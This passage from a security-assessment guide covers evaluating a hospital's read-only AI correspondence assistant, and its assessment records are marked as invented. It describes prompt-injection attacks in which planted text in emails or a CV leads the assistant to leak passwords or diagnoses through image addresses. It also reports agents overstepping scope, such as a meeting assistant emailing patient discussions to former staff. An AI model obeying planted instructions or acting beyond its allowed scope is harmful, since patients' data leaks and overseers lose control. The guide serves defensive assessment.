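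OWASP states that AISVS is not a governance framework, a risk management framework or a list of recommended tools. The hospital could therefore meet every requirement at level 2 without deciding whether the assistant should read personnel files, or who may accept the remaining risk.

Requirement numbers can change between versions, so OWASP recommends citing them in the form v1.0-C9.4.3. A vendor that cites a number without the version may have checked its product against a different rule. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." In an April 2026 draft, the corresponding rule was numbered 9.4.4 and also required rapid revocation after a suspected compromise. Logging was chapter 13 in a March draft and is chapter 12 in version 1.0.

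The spring 2026 drafts still show the kind of requirement that matters for an agent with read access, as long as the assessor tests against the released wording.

Chapter 5 of OWASP's April draft covers access control. Its first requirement is that all people and service accounts sign in through a central identity provider, the system that confirms who each user is. An assessor can check this by disabling a test employee's central account and then trying every other way into the assistant, such as a separate password for the vendor's website. If one works, former employees may be able to get in the same way.

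Chapter 8 covers memory, embeddings and vector databases, which store embeddings. Under a useful FINOS control on the same subject, the database should not return stored embeddings to whoever sends a query. Attackers can turn embeddings back into text, so a search service that returns them exposes more than the passages it displays. The assessor can query the service directly and check the reply for embeddings, which appear as long lists of numbers.

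The April draft of Chapter 9, OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, covers agents and requires that access decisions be "enforced by application logic or a policy engine, never by the AI model itself". *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) similarly states that "prompts express intent, not policy". A system that relies on the model's standing instructions to withhold other people's files would fail the OWASP requirement.

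The same draft also requires the system to check the agent's own permissions and the user's delegated permissions separately, and to refuse access if either is insufficient. This is the U ∩ A part of the permitted read set. The draft also bars the agent from using the user's own credentials. A connector that stores the secretary's password would fail, but one that signs in under its own identity and presents a token showing it acts for the secretary could pass.

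Much of the draft chapter concerns agents that change things, with requirements on spending limits, approval of irreversible actions, and rollback when a task fails. An assessor reviewing a read-only agent can mark many of these requirements "not applicable", but should give a reason each time, because the entry will be wrong as soon as somebody connects a write tool.

OWASP's draft *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)* would have organisations log details such as the user, session and model version, but not the text of prompts and answers by default. It allows full text when the software detects a security event, or with the user's explicit consent and a documented legal basis. This default protects patients because it avoids copying their records into the log. But nothing detected the theft of Mr Marsh's diagnosis, so under this rule the log would not contain the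 answer that carried the diagnosis in an image address.

By contrast, OWASP's draft agent chapter requires logs to include the parameters of tool calls, which often contain a patient's name. The hospital could keep the full text in a restricted store, record its legal basis and, if the released version contains the same rule, list this as a deliberate departure from the requirement. A smaller organisation with less sensitive data might reasonably follow the privacy rule and accept that some incidents will remain unexplained.

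A customer can't check most of AISVS alone. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post about the draft, estimates that teams using another company's model through an online service control perhaps 10% of what the standard covers. They can't inspect the training data, for example. The figure is one writer's impression, but software buyers will recognize the problem. The Frontier Model Forum recommends structuring security guidance around the layers that each party controls. The hospital can do this by adding a column to its copy of the requirements to show whether the hospital, the vendor or the model's developer has to supply the evidence. It can then use the vendor's rows as the questions in the tender.

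### Risk lists and unfinished standards

OWASP also publishes two lists of ten risks. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), starts with "Agent Goal Hijack" and gives EchoLeak as an example. The 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) says draws on research into thousands of real incidents, lists "Excessive Agency" third. This means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.

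OWASP describes its risk lists as raising awareness, and an assessor can't pass or fail a product against an entry such as "Agent Goal Hijack". Assessors can best use the lists to check that an assessment covers the common threats. The ranking matters less, because it reflects incidents across many organisations, and a risk ranked eighth could be the worst one for a hospital.

In the announcement of the 2026 list, Bargury, who elsewhere compared keeping data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole, advises readers to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts", which is close to the case for least privilege. The announcement also reports that OWASP has received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to extend the project's guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running.

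NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, into sets of controls for agents, which it calls overlays. These were still proposals in late October 2026, so a supplier's claim to comply with one refers to a document that doesn't exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum considers SP 800-53 itself still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent.

ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as the standard EN 304 223. Sotiropoulos notes in slides for a NIST event that the implementation guide for a British code of practice is now part of ETSI's work on these requirements. The requirements give developers and operators duties across the life of a system. Most are general enough to apply to any AI system, so an assessor still has to decide how to test a particular agent and what result counts as a pass.

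ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on security threats to AI systems. It circulated as a draft international standard in 2025, so an assessor should check whether ISO has published the final text before citing it. Because the document offers recommendations, a supplier's claim to follow it does not show that the supplier has passed any assessment.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What an assessor can do with it |
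|---|---|---|
| OWASP AISVS | Version 1.0 released, next minor version in progress | Test against its requirements |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Current editions from December 2025 (agents) and 2026 (LLM applications) | Check the list of threats for omissions |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed | Use SP 800-53 for the infrastructure and wait for the rest |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Turn its general requirements into specific tests |
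| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in 2025, final text to be checked | Use it as advice on threats and countermeasures |

An organisation subject to several frameworks doesn't need a separate test for each. OWASP's September announcement includes a crosswalk between its guidance and other frameworks. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a related project called MOSAIC, which uses a shared taxonomy to link the controls in different AI security standards. The hospital could run one permission test and cite the result wherever the crosswalk shows a matching requirement.

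### What audit reports and certificates show

Vendors often answer detailed security questions by sending a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. These are worth having because they cover things a customer can't observe, such as whether the vendor removes former employees' accounts and repairs its servers. But they rarely cover how an agent behaves.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a service provider's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the accountant's tests and any exceptions found.

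If the vendor's Type 2 report covers January to June and the vendor launched the assistant in September, the report may be excellent evidence about the vendor's document storage but provide none about the assistant. It may also leave out the company that runs the model, if the vendor chose to exclude its subcontractors' controls. A section on "complementary user entity controls" lists what the auditor assumed customers do themselves, such as reviewing who has access. If the hospital doesn't do those things, the auditor's conclusion may not hold there.

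An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an organisation's information security management system meets the standard within a stated scope, which could be one office or one product. The accompanying statement of applicability is more informative because it lists which controls the organisation selected and why. Neither document shows whether the file index filters its results by user.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, "AI management system", shows that the organisation has policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI and that an auditor checked them. OWASP's *1. General controls* describes the standard's focus as governance and contrasts it with another standard about engineering. Beard writes that governance documentation alone "does not prove that AI controls work". Beard's employer, LRQA, sells security testing, but the point follows from what the standard covers. A company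 could have a careful procedure for approving new features and still approve a chat window that loads outside images.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to obtain reports of this kind and check whether AI-specific risks were in scope. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommend that customers look for gaps that matter to their own use and raise them with the provider. The hospital would first ask whether the auditor examined the assistant or only the company that sells it.

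Some certifications address AI agents more directly. HITRUST, whose certifications are common in American health care, has an access control requirement specifically for "AI agents, skills, and plugins". HITRUST tells assessors to check, among other things, whether a policy exists, even an undocumented one. The hospital should ask for the part of the assessment that examined how the control works in practice, because a policy won't stop a connector from opening the wrong record.

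### Ranking the evidence

For a claim about how the agent behaves, such as "the secretary can't retrieve a personnel file", the usual order from strongest to weakest is:

1. The hospital's own test of the product, with its own settings and connectors.
2. An independent test, if the report describes the method and the version tested.
3. An export of the configuration.
4. A contract term.
5. A certificate.
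6. A marketing claim.

The hospital's own test ranks first because it is the only one that includes the hospital's folders, groups and old sharing mistakes. A poor test loses that advantage. Ten prompts tried in one afternoon are weaker evidence that a product resists planted instructions than ten days of testing by skilled outsiders, even though the outsiders used another organization's data.

The review should also check that the assessors were independent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* ask for declarations that the assessors are independent of every component's vendor, and for evidence that the assessment covered connected third-party models. If a vendor supplies the method and the counts for its own test, that test is only slightly weaker evidence than an independent one.

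A configuration export shows which settings were in place on a known date. It is weaker evidence than a test because software can ignore a setting, as Copilot did with the confidential labels. But an export can cover 400 accounts at once, while a test samples a few. Used together, the export can show that every account has the same exclusions, and the test can show that the exclusions work for one of them.

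A contract term is a promise, so it doesn't show that a claim is true today, but it gives the vendor a reason to keep the claim true and the hospital a remedy if it isn't. A certificate ranks lower because it usually doesn't address the specific claim. However, an audit report that describes a test of the exact control in question should rank as an independent test.

The order changes for facts that customers can't observe. The hospital could ask the assistant questions for a year without learning whether the vendor trains models on the answers. The best evidence available is a contract term and an audit report that covers the practice, and the assessor should record that nobody has tested the vendor's claim.

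Evidence can also go out of date when the product changes. If the vendor replaces the model, last month's attack test no longer covers the product the hospital uses, but last month's test of the file store's token check may still be valid. The assessor can note beside each item which change would make it out of date.

### The provider's handling of data

To answer the question about Mrs Hale, the assistant usually sends the emails, passages and patient record to the vendor's computers, which often forward them to the company that runs the model. The hospital's permissions, even when correct, don't control what happens to the data there. The assessor needs the following from the vendor in writing.

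| Subject | What to obtain | What a short answer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | How long each store keeps questions, retrieved text and answers | Caches, error reports, and copies kept to detect misuse |
| Training | A term that forbids using the hospital's data to train or improve models | Feedback buttons, and data with the names removed |
| Subcontractors | A list of companies, what each one receives, and notice before it changes | The company that runs the model, or the search company |
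| Location | The countries where the provider stores the data and those where it processes the data | Processing elsewhere at busy times, and support staff abroad |
| Staff access | Who can read conversations, for what reasons, and a log of each occasion | People who review conversations that a filter has flagged |
| Deletion | A deadline after a request and after the contract ends | Backups, embeddings and memory |
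| Model changes | The version in use, and a notice period before a new one | Changes to filters, tools or the chat window |

The hospital wants its provider to delete logs quickly but may need a log months later. It can meet both needs by exporting the log to its own restricted store and having the provider delete its copy after, say, 30 days. This retention period must be long enough for the hospital to notice a failed export.

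The provider should explain separately how it deletes the agent's memory, because a promise to delete "conversations" may not cover the notes the agent made from them. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it, partly to prevent the agent from reusing tool results from earlier sessions. To test deletion, the assessor can have the agent remember an invented phrase, ask for it to be deleted, and then ask about it in a new session. If the agent repeats the phrase, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the phrase could still be in a store the agent no longer searches, so the hospital also needs the provider's written confirmation.

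Notice of a model change is useful only if the hospital has time to act on it. The skilled testers in the earlier plan needed ten working days, or two calendar weeks, not counting time to repair faults or write a report. A notice period of 30 days would leave about two weeks for that. The hospital also needs the right to postpone the change or suspend the assistant, since otherwise it could discover a serious weakness and be unable to stop the new version from going live. Some urgent security fixes can't wait 30 days, so the contract could allow those immediately and require the provider to explain them afterwards.

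The contract should also cover faults that the provider discovers on its own. Microsoft did not plan to tell customers about the gap in Copilot's audit log, and a hospital that had relied on that log would have wanted to know.

### Legal documents that cover the same ground

The law may already require the hospital to write down much of this. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. This includes large-scale processing of health data, which would very likely cover an assistant that reads 400 mailboxes and the patient records.

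The impact assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, explain whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. The security assessment can supply most of the description, the threats and the controls, but it usually doesn't cover whether the processing is necessary. Considering necessity also supports giving the assistant the appointments-only view of the patient records. The impact assessment also covers harm to patients, while security staff may think first about harm to the hospital. If the risk would remain high despite the measures, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult the data protection regulator before the processing starts, so the person who approves the assistant needs to see both documents.

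A vendor that handles personal data on the hospital's behalf is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract with it. The processor may act only on the hospital's documented instructions. It must bind its staff to confidentiality, keep the data secure, get authorisation for subcontractors, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. These terms cover most of the subjects in the table above, at least in outline. They don't set a retention period for the life of the contract or mention new model versions, so the hospital has to negotiate terms for both.

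In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires the organisations it covers to make an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their electronic health information. They must also keep their security measures under review, and connecting an agent to patient records calls for a new review. A vendor that handles the information for them is normally a "business associate" and needs its own contract. The rule doesn't prescribe a format for the risk analysis, so the assessment of the agent could be part of it. The hospital must keep the required documentation, including the risk analysis, for six years, but this doesn't by itself require it to keep every conversation with the agent for that long.

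These documents have different readers and legal effects, so merging them would be awkward. But if three departments separately describe what the assistant reads, at least one description will soon be wrong. The hospital can instead keep a single inventory of data, recipients and controls, and have each document refer to a dated version of it.

### Faults that belong to one product

Vendor-neutral criteria may be too general to find real faults. For example, an assessor who tested ten ordinary files could record a pass and miss Copilot's fault with the Sent and Drafts folders, the permission limit in Azure AI Search, and the permissive default labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

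The criticism is fair, and the usual answer is a product annex. Each entry in the annex connects a known weakness or limit in one product to the criterion that it could violate. For the permission limit, it might read:

- **Criterion:** every kind of search returns only items that the user could open directly.
- **Product:** Azure AI Search with SharePoint, with the version and date.
- **Known limit:** permissions beyond 1,000 entries on a file may not be enforced.
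- **Extra test:** share a file with 1,001 invented users individually, then search for it as the last of them and as somebody who isn't on the list.

When the hospital changes supplier, it replaces the annex and keeps the criteria. Vendors' security advisories and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities are good sources of entries for the annex. OWASP's research wiki is another, because for each AISVS requirement it lists attacks, real incidents and ways of checking.

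The annex can only list faults that somebody has already found, so the assessor still has to test the criterion itself. For example, an annex entry for SearchLeak in July 2026 could have read "data leaves through Bing image search, fixed in June". An assessor who only checked that the fix was in place would have missed the Bing route that ReLeak used. They would have had a chance of finding it by testing whether any image in an answer could cause a request to an outside server, including through services on the list of allowed domains.

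## A completed assessment record, from scope to decision

Once the tests are finished and the vendor has sent its answers, the hospital's assessor can fill in the record and pass it to the person who decides. Everything about the hospital below is invented, including the job titles, dates and test results.

### The record

The entries describe the assistant as the vendor delivered it, with web search on and images displayed.

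| Entry | Finding (all values invented) | Background section |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Correspondence assistant, model version 5.2, configuration 37, from every source of text to every place an answer can go. Tests ran from 19 October to 27 November 2026 | What an agent with read access is |
| Responsibilities | Owner: head of outpatient administration. Approves access: information governance lead. Monitors: security team. Reviews incidents: data protection officer. Can stop it: on-call IT manager | What an agent with read access is |
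| Data sources | 400 mailboxes, an index of 2 million files, and a view of the patient records that includes diagnoses | Retrieval boundaries |
| Read set | A clinic secretary's session can reach one mailbox, 28,000 files and 6,000 patients' records. The task calls for 12,000 of the files | Retrieval boundaries |
| Access tests | Only the 4 permitted combinations out of 16 succeeded. Removing a user from a group took effect in 10 minutes, and removing a group from a folder took 7 days | Retrieval boundaries |
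| Entry points | Eight, with memory off. Of 200 sampled files, 46 contain an outsider's text | Prompt injection and outbound routes |
| Outbound routes | Outside images load, outside links work, web searches leave the hospital, and staff copy answers into letters | Prompt injection and outbound routes |
| Limits in code | Permission checks on every source, and closed personnel and legal folders. No code restricts what an answer displays | Limits that hold when the model is fooled |
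| Limits that depend on a model | Standing instructions, the developer's training and an injection classifier | Limits that hold when the model is fooled |
| Attack tests | Of 480 planted texts, 402 reached the model, 11 sent a marker to the test server and 23 produced a false appointment date. Skilled testers succeeded on their first day | Testing resistance to planted instructions |
| Ordinary work | The assistant answered 184 of 200 real questions correctly | Testing resistance to planted instructions |
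| Logging | The log links users, calls and items but omits the raw answer. In the rehearsal, the investigator found the planted email but not what had left | Logging |
| Provider evidence | The contract forbids training on hospital data and promises deletion after 30 days and 14 days' notice of a new model. The SOC 2 report predates the assistant | Review criteria that apply to any vendor |
| Open findings | Seven, F1 to F7 | |
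| Residual risk | Too high as delivered. Without web search and image display: false answers, careless copying by staff, and copies held by the provider | |
| Decision | Refuse the assistant as delivered. Approve it without web search and image display for 60 users, on conditions. Chief operating officer, 4 December 2026 | |
| Review date | 4 March 2027, or sooner if a listed change occurs | |

The five responsibilities come from a blog post by Britain's NCSC, which New Business reprinted. The NCSC wants organisations to assign them before connecting an agent to real data, and to make sure the people responsible are "empowered and incentivised to intervene". The hospital authorised whoever is on call to stop the assistant, because the owner works office hours.

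### How the findings combine

| Finding | What it allows by itself | Action |
|---|---|---|
| F1. All 400 users can open 14 files that contain salaries, disciplinary letters or passwords | A curious colleague can read them | Correct the permissions and change the passwords before launch |
| F2. Nearly a quarter of the sampled files contain an outsider's text | An outsider can put instructions in front of the model | Accept, since nobody can review 2 million files |
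| F3. The chat window loads outside images and links to outside sites | Nothing, unless an address contains data | Switch to plain text before launch |
| F4. The log omits the raw answer | Nothing, until somebody has to investigate | Store raw answers under restricted access before launch |
| F5. Withdrawing access to a folder takes up to 7 days | A group can keep reading files it should have lost | Run ingestion nightly by 15 January |
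| F6. A link can supply a pre-written question | An outsider's text arrives as the user's own | Have the vendor disable this before launch |
| F7. The vendor gives 14 days' notice of a new model | A new version can go live before the hospital has finished testing it | Negotiate 30 days and a right to postpone |

Together, F1, F2 and F3 let a job applicant steal a password, though an assessor who rated them one at a time might call each moderate. The applicant sends a CV with planted instructions, and somebody in personnel saves it to a shared folder. When a manager asks about the vacancy, the assistant reads the CV, searches for passwords and finds the one for the staff rota system in an open file. It then displays an image whose address contains the password, which sends the password to the applicant. If staff can log in to the rota system from home, the applicant can too, and can change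 the rota even though the assistant has no write tools. Because of F4, the hospital would know that the assistant had opened the file but not whether the password had been sent outside the hospital.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies say that security risks in agents often come from interactions between components, so examining each component separately is not enough. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from a loss the organisation wants to prevent and works back to the conditions that would allow it. A full analysis is a lot of work for an assistant that finds letters. The assessor can do a small version by writing down a loss, such as "an outsider learns a patient's diagnosis", and listing the findings that would together cause it.

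Doing this for several losses shows which repair to make first. Fixing F1 protects the passwords but leaves the diagnoses exposed, whereas fixing F3 stops both from being stolen through images and links. It also shows that F7 is a security problem as well as a contractual one, because an update could reopen F3 before anyone at the hospital had tested it.

### Three configurations

The hospital compared the assistant as delivered with two alternatives:

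- **Closed display.** The assistant has no web search, and the chat window shows plain text without images or outside links.
- **Split mail.** The assistant keeps web search and image display, but handles outside mail in a separate session that can read the user's mailbox and nothing else. The main session can read the files and the patient records but no outside mail.

| Invented result | As delivered | Closed display | Split mail |
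|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider could obtain | Anything the user's session can read | Only what staff copy into a message | Through an email, one mailbox. Through a planted file or web page, files and patient records |
| Planted texts that sent data out | 11 of 480 | 0 of 420 | 10 of 480, of which 7 sent patient-record data |
| Skilled testers | Data out on day 1 | No data out in ten days | Patient record out on day 3, through a CV |
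| Planted texts that produced a false appointment date | 23 of 480 | 21 of 420 | 22 of 480 |
| Real questions answered correctly | 184 of 200 | 177 of 200 | 149 of 200 |
| What staff lose | Nothing | Web searches, pictures of scanned letters, and working links in quoted emails | Single answers that draw on both an outside email and a patient record |

As delivered, the assistant makes it too easy for an outsider to steal data. Four of the 60 planted emails caused it to send data out. At that rate, an outsider who sent ten such emails would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

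With the closed display, web pages no longer reach the model, which removes one entry point, so the testers made 420 attempts. None succeeded, which by itself would leave an upper bound of about 0.7% on the success rate. The testers also fed the chat window 40 prepared answers, with images and links in every notation it accepts, and none caused a request to the test server. This is better evidence than the failed attempts. The model was still as easy to redirect as before, which is why false appointment dates were about as common in all three configurations.

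Split mail gives weaker protection than the closed display and loses more correct answers, though many people would think of it first because most known attacks arrive by email. Outsiders also wrote part of the file index, which the main session still reads with images on, and a secretary can undo the separation by pasting an email into the main session. Staff lose 35 correct answers with split mail, compared with 7 with the closed display. One of the 35 is the answer to the question about Mrs Hale, which needs both the GP's email and the hospital's files.

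Adopting both changes might mean up to 42 fewer correct answers, and split mail would mostly protect a route that the closed display already blocks. The hospital therefore chose the closed display alone and would reconsider split mail if staff ever got images back.

### Why a single risk score hides the comparison

Many organisations rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The hospital's risk register might give these scores for an attack by email:

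| Configuration | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Closed display | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Split mail | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Both alternatives score eight, but they would fail in different ways. With the closed display, theft is unlikely, but an attacker could reach patient records through an undiscovered gap. With split mail, a persistent attacker will probably get something, usually the contents of one mailbox. A hospital might reasonably prefer either, but it can't choose between them by score alone.

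The score for split mail also covers only an attack by email. For an attack through a CV in a shared folder, the impact is 4 again and the score could return to 16. Somebody reading the register a year later wouldn't know which attack the assessor scored. The score doesn't account for the loss of correct answers or the false appointment dates.

Multiplying the ratings is also doubtful, because they only put things in order. A likelihood of 4 isn't necessarily twice a likelihood of 2, and the product has no unit. ASD's ACSC suggests classifying an agent's actions by reversibility as well as impact and likelihood. That helps here, because staff can correct a false appointment date if they notice it in time, but they can't make a diagnosis private again once a newspaper has it. If the hospital's register requires a number, the assessor can enter one and attach the comparison of configurations.

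### Refusal, restricted use or acceptance

In the May 2026 guidance, the six agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, start small, assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in the edition last modified in September, still gives the same advice.

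Many organisations have gone further than this. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, done for the security company Imprivata, in which 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Public bodies in the same country can take conflicting approaches. Britain's NCSC co-wrote the May guidance, and in June, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Microsoft 365 Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and support staff. The intended users include medical secretaries, who would use it to draft patient letters. According to Microsoft (2026), NHS trusts will also be able to build their own agents.

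**The case for refusal** begins with the plain meaning of the recommendation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC as expecting benefits where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk". Finding letters is repetitive and well understood, but a diagnosis is sensitive whatever the agent's settings. Agents can also disclose health data without an attacker. Bettelheim describes an AI meeting assistant that used a recurring calendar invitation to join a call between hospital physicians in Ontario in 2024. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

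Other evidence for refusal is less relevant to a read-only assistant. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident, but the incidents included operational disruption as well as data exposure. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the low-risk advice to individuals after an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The hospital's assistant has no tool that could make such a change.

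Refusing the assistant also has drawbacks. NHS England reports from a trial with more than 30,000 staff that Copilot could save an average of 43 minutes per person per day. The hospital's assistant only finds letters, so it should save less, but even a tenth of that time would give its 400 users a total of about 29 hours a day. Refusal may also fail to keep agents out. In Imprivata's survey, 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells security products and benefits from alarm, but the problem is familiar to IT departments. An assistant that a secretary has connected privately could be riskier than the one the hospital refused.

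**The case for restricted use** is that an organisation can reduce the risk of a sensitive task by limiting what the agent can do. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 supports this approach. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should decide how much risk they will accept, then add safeguards wherever the consequences of failure would exceed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that they should not rely solely on safeguards built into the model, and that the NCSC recommends denying network connections by default where possible for higher-risk uses. The closed display applies the same idea to the chat window.

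One objection is that restrictions tend to loosen. Staff may ask for the pictures of scanned letters back, and a pilot that has gone well for three months is a persuasive reason to agree. Opinions also differ on how much human checking a restricted agent needs. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that a US customs official always wanted a person in the loop, while an official at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had the staff for it. The hospital can ask for less than constant checking by having a secretary open the appointment in the record system before giving a patient a date. This takes seconds and catches the most likely false answer.

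The decision to accept the risk should have a named owner because somebody has to weigh the benefits against the risk, and an outside agency can't do that for a particular hospital. The agencies tell organisations to define risk ownership in their policies, and the NCSC says that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for its consequences. A careful record also has legal value. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that modelling threats before deployment may help create a "defensible record" that the organisation considered the risks.

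However, a signature doesn't make the assistant any safer, and the patients who would be harmed are not the ones signing. If the hospital accepted the assistant as delivered, it would be relying on its staff to notice a theft in progress. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Delinea in which 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on AI access to data, but fewer than one in five organisations had caught their latest case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening.

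The disagreement is over whether limits outside the model can make a sensitive task acceptably safe. The hospital's evidence suggests they can protect adequately against automatic data theft through the chat window, because the testers could check the display directly. They can't do the same for false answers, so the hospital relies on the secretary to check for those. This supports restricted use, with a named person accepting the remaining risk, but not approving the assistant as delivered. If the vendor couldn't block theft through the display, the hospital would be right to refuse the assistant.

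The chief operating officer approved the closed display for 60 users in two clinics until the review date. Before launch, the hospital must fix F1, F3, F4 and F6 and give clerical users the patient-record view without diagnoses. The approval notes that the assistant still departs from the agencies' recommendation by reading health data, and gives the reasons. The officer also accepted F2 and, until their deadlines, F5 and F7. If the vendor announces a new model before F7 is settled, the hospital will suspend the assistant until it has finished testing.

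### Changes that reopen the assessment

Few changes require the hospital to repeat everything.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Planted texts at every entry point, the ten-day skilled test and the 200 real questions | Access and display tests |
| New connector | The four-account test and a query with no user attached, then planted texts in the new source and a log rehearsal | Display tests |
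| New tool | Outbound tests of everything the tool can contact, and the skilled test. If the tool can change data, also every requirement marked "not applicable" because the assistant was read-only | Access tests of the existing sources |
| New display feature | Prepared answers in every notation, with the test server left running overnight | Access tests |
| Memory switched on, or kept for longer | Planted texts that try to leave a note, followed by questions in a later session and from another user's account. Then the deletion test, and a check that the log links each note to its source | Display tests |
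| New user group | The four-account test with an account from that group added, and open questions about salaries and passwords | Attack tests, if the group has the same tools and sources |
| Published vulnerability | The criterion that the flaw could break, on every route and not only the one the vendor repaired, plus a search of past logs for signs of use | Everything else, unless the search finds something |

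The hospital keeps a new tool, connector, display feature or memory setting switched off until its tests pass. A published vulnerability is more urgent because the weakness may already be present. The assessor tests for it the same day if possible, and the on-call manager suspends the assistant if the weakness is present or nobody can test for it.

Some changes arrive without notice, so the security team exports the configuration every week and compares it with the approved one. Scheduled reviews cover changes that no export shows, such as staff moving to other jobs. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports the security company Nudge Security's finding that an AI tool keeps the access an employee gave it until somebody withdraws that access, even if the employee stopped using the tool long ago. At each review, the hospital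 compares its list of approved agents and users with those actually connected.

### First steps after a suspected disclosure

Suppose that during the pilot a patient complains that a stranger knows their diagnosis. The hospital should suspend the assistant before confirming whether it was responsible, because restoring it takes only minutes.

1. **Stop the assistant.** The on-call IT manager disables it for everyone, ends open sessions and blocks its connections to the data sources and the model. Revoking credentials may not be enough, since Help Net Security notes that some organisations can revoke them at once but need longer to end an agent's session. The manager checks that a conversation opened earlier has really stopped. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone must be able to do this "immediately, without a meeting".

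2. **Save the evidence.** The security team copies the assistant's log, the raw answers, the web proxy's log and the current configuration, and asks the vendor to suspend its 30-day deletion. It keeps any suspicious email or file but moves it where no agent can retrieve it. Crowell & Moring quote a clause proposed for US government contracts that would require AI contractors to keep logs and forensic images for at least 90 days after an incident. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports that British ministers are preparing proposals that could require some organisations to preserve such evidence and to notify others affected.

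3. **Find out what the assistant read and what left.** The investigator starts from the session that opened the patient's record and lists everything in its context window, because the complaint may concern only part of the loss. A search for the same sender or planted text shows which other sessions it reached. The investigator also looks for other agents connected to the user's account. Nudge Security warns that when an agent runs on an employee's credentials, the logs show the employee, so a tool that the secretary set up privately could look like the secretary's own activity.

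4. **Change exposed credentials.** Staff replace every password or key among the items the assistant read, whether or not there is proof that it left. If the provider itself may have lost data, they also replace the tokens it holds. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

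5. **Tell the people who need to know.** The data protection officer and the hospital's lawyers hear on the first day, because the GDPR's deadline for notifying the regulator runs from when the hospital becomes aware of a breach and is a matter of hours, not weeks. The first notice can be incomplete. The hospital tells affected patients what left, if it knows, and what it still doesn't know.

6. **Repair, retest and decide again.** ASD's ACSC recommends investigating incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA that looks for causes across the whole system. If the cause was a planted email, the investigation would also ask why the display let the data out and why no test had found the gap. The assessor adds a test that reproduces the failure, and the assistant stays off until it passes that test and the chief operating officer signs a new decision.
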